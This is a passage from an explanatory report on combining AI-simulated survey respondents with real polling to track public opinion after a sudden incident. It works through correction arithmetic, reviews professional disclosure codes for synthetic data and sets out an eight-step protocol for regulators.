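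A correction that used to work can fail after a sudden event. In these invented figures, every simulated citizen reads the hospital story, but many real people miss it.

| | Before the incident | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated support | 60 | 75 |
| Real support | 52 | 56 |
| Correction needed | −8 | −19 |

If the vendor applies the old correction to the new simulation, it reports 67 per cent support, 11 points too high. The estimated rise is 15 points, exactly what the uncorrected simulation predicted, because a constant correction cancels out of a shift. In general,

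corrected shift = simulated shift + (new correction − old correction).

Only interviews after the event can supply the new correction. Here the corrected shift is 15 + (−19 + 8), or 4 points.

The interviews also determine how certain the answer is. Suppose the old poll had 1,000 respondents, the new one has 400, and the simulation has an R² of 0.10 both times. The standard error of the shift is about 2.8 points, compared with 2.9 without the simulation. Re-interviewing 400 of the original respondents would reduce it to about 2.1, using the earlier figures for how many people change sides. A simulation could in principle reduce it further by predicting who will change. But ConsumerSim explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in change between people who started out alike. With a simulation that predicted change only that well, 400 interviews would give about the same precision as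 403 without it.

Simulation looks more useful for the breakdown by party, since 400 interviews might include only 120 Republicans. The vendor can combine the real overall result with the simulated gap between the group and everyone else:

group estimate = real overall share + (simulated group share − simulated overall share).

If simulated Republicans are at 60 per cent and the simulated public is at 75, subtracting that 15-point gap from the real public's 56 per cent gives an estimate of 41 per cent for Republicans. In the weekly polls, this adjustment made the best model's estimates as informative as 116 interviews per group, up from 27, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised the figure to 163. The adjustment relies on the simulation making similar errors for the group and for the public. News that divides the parties could make those errors differ, so the vendor should compare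 the 41 per cent with what the 120 real Republicans said.

### Four uses and their checks

Simulations are safest where real answers will soon expose their mistakes, as when testing a questionnaire. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes running simulated respondents through a survey to find ambiguous wording or questions that lead to the wrong follow-up. Wrongly flagging a good question wastes an hour of the regulator's time, but if the simulation misses a confusing one, the whole poll may measure the wrong thing. It could miss a term like "AI agent", which a model can define but many respondents won't understand. The regulator can check for such problems at little expense by asking about ten real people to explain each question in their own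 words.

Simulation can also help a pollster decide which questions to leave out of a survey. Bang and colleagues compared two ways of using an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the simulation's estimates was equivalent to 81 interviews per question, while asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to 72. So it is better to ask every question if the questionnaire isn't too long. If some questions must be cut, the pollster should keep one from each set of similar questions and cover a range of topics. Simulated answers could hide a shift in opinion on the omitted questions, so the pollster can check by asking those questions to 100 randomly chosen respondents.

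The regulator could run a simulation every day and poll again when it predicts a large enough shift, such as 3 points or more. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary poll. A missed shift is worse, because the regulator goes on using old figures without knowing they are wrong. ConsumerSim missed a large shift in June 2025. If old polls of 1,000 people were typically 4 points out of date, each would be only about as informative as 130 new interviews. If they were typically 10 points out of date, each would be about as informative as 23. The regulator should therefore also poll on fixed dates, even when the simulation predicts no change.

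Finally, a simulation can suggest who might change their minds. If it points to older women who use hospitals often, for example, the pollster could interview more of them. If the guess is wrong, those interviews go to people whose views hardly changed, and the survey may include too few of the people whose views did. Keeping most of the sample random limits this risk. The regulator should also write the guess down before the survey, because checking many groups afterwards can turn up a shift by chance. If it checks 20 independent groups in which opinion did not change, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant shift at the usual 5 per cent level.

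### What to call the results

Professional bodies have begun to set rules for presenting simulated answers. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, simulated respondents are not "participants", and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must explain how they generated the responses, how many humans answered and what human checks they made. A vendor following the code couldn't tell the regulator that it had "polled 1,000 citizens" if it had simulated them.

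Rothschild and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose the model version, settings and prompts when they can. They also suggest wording for reports based only on simulated answers, including the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." Prediction-powered inference does give a margin of error, but only because it includes real interviews.

The joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association for market researchers, requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas, and how much human oversight there was (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). When publishing findings, researchers and clients must both disclose any significant role that AI or synthetic data played. The code has no rule against calling the result a survey.

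Both codes prohibit misleading results, but neither specifically requires a vendor to report how many set-ups it tried and discarded. A client could follow every disclosure rule and still publish the most convenient of 20 simulations. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the vendor to choose one set-up in advance.

Some research organisations go further than the codes. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, although its researchers use AI for tasks such as sorting written answers into categories. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* takes the position in its title. Both organisations survey real people, so they have a commercial or institutional interest in the question as well as expertise.

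In *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research* (*Nature*, 2026), Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues say there is a real risk of synthetic respondents replacing people, but point out that survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. That history is less reassuring about simulations that replace surveys than about those that support them, because people still answered the questions when pollsters moved from door-to-door interviews to telephones and then to the internet.

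### A protocol for the next incident

An AI developer or regulator could combine simulations and real surveys as follows. The sample sizes are suggestions, and several steps have to happen before an incident.

1. Recruit a panel of about 1,000 randomly selected people and ask them a fixed set of questions every two months. Include the exact measures the organisation might take, such as suspending a product, and offer a "don't know" answer.
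2. Choose one model, one prompt and one way of adding news, and test them on past events that the model can't have learned about in training. Have someone other than the vendor check the results.
3. When a story breaks, ask a few hundred people whether they have heard it and where. Give the news to the same proportion of simulated citizens in each group.
4. Run the simulation with the story, without it and with an irrelevant story of the same length. Use the same model version throughout, and repeat each run to see how much the answers vary by chance.
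5. Register the forecast before the first interview. It should state the expected shift and a range, the expected shift for each party, and how much of the change will remain after a month. Register the no-change forecast, a simple party-cue forecast and a human forecaster's estimate with it. If publishing them would reveal a planned suspension, leave a sealed copy with an independent body until the decision is public.
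6. Re-interview as many of the panel as possible before the decision, and put the same questions to some new people to check whether panel membership has affected the answers. Use these interviews to correct the simulation. If the two disagree, rely on the interviews.
7. If there is no time for interviews, record that the decision had no public input and don't present the simulation as a substitute. A regulator that has to act on safety grounds could make the suspension temporary and poll people before renewing it.
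8. Publish the forecasts, the real results and the skill scores together, including the failures. Interview the panel again a month later to see whether the shift lasted, and use the accumulated record to decide how much weight the next simulation deserves.
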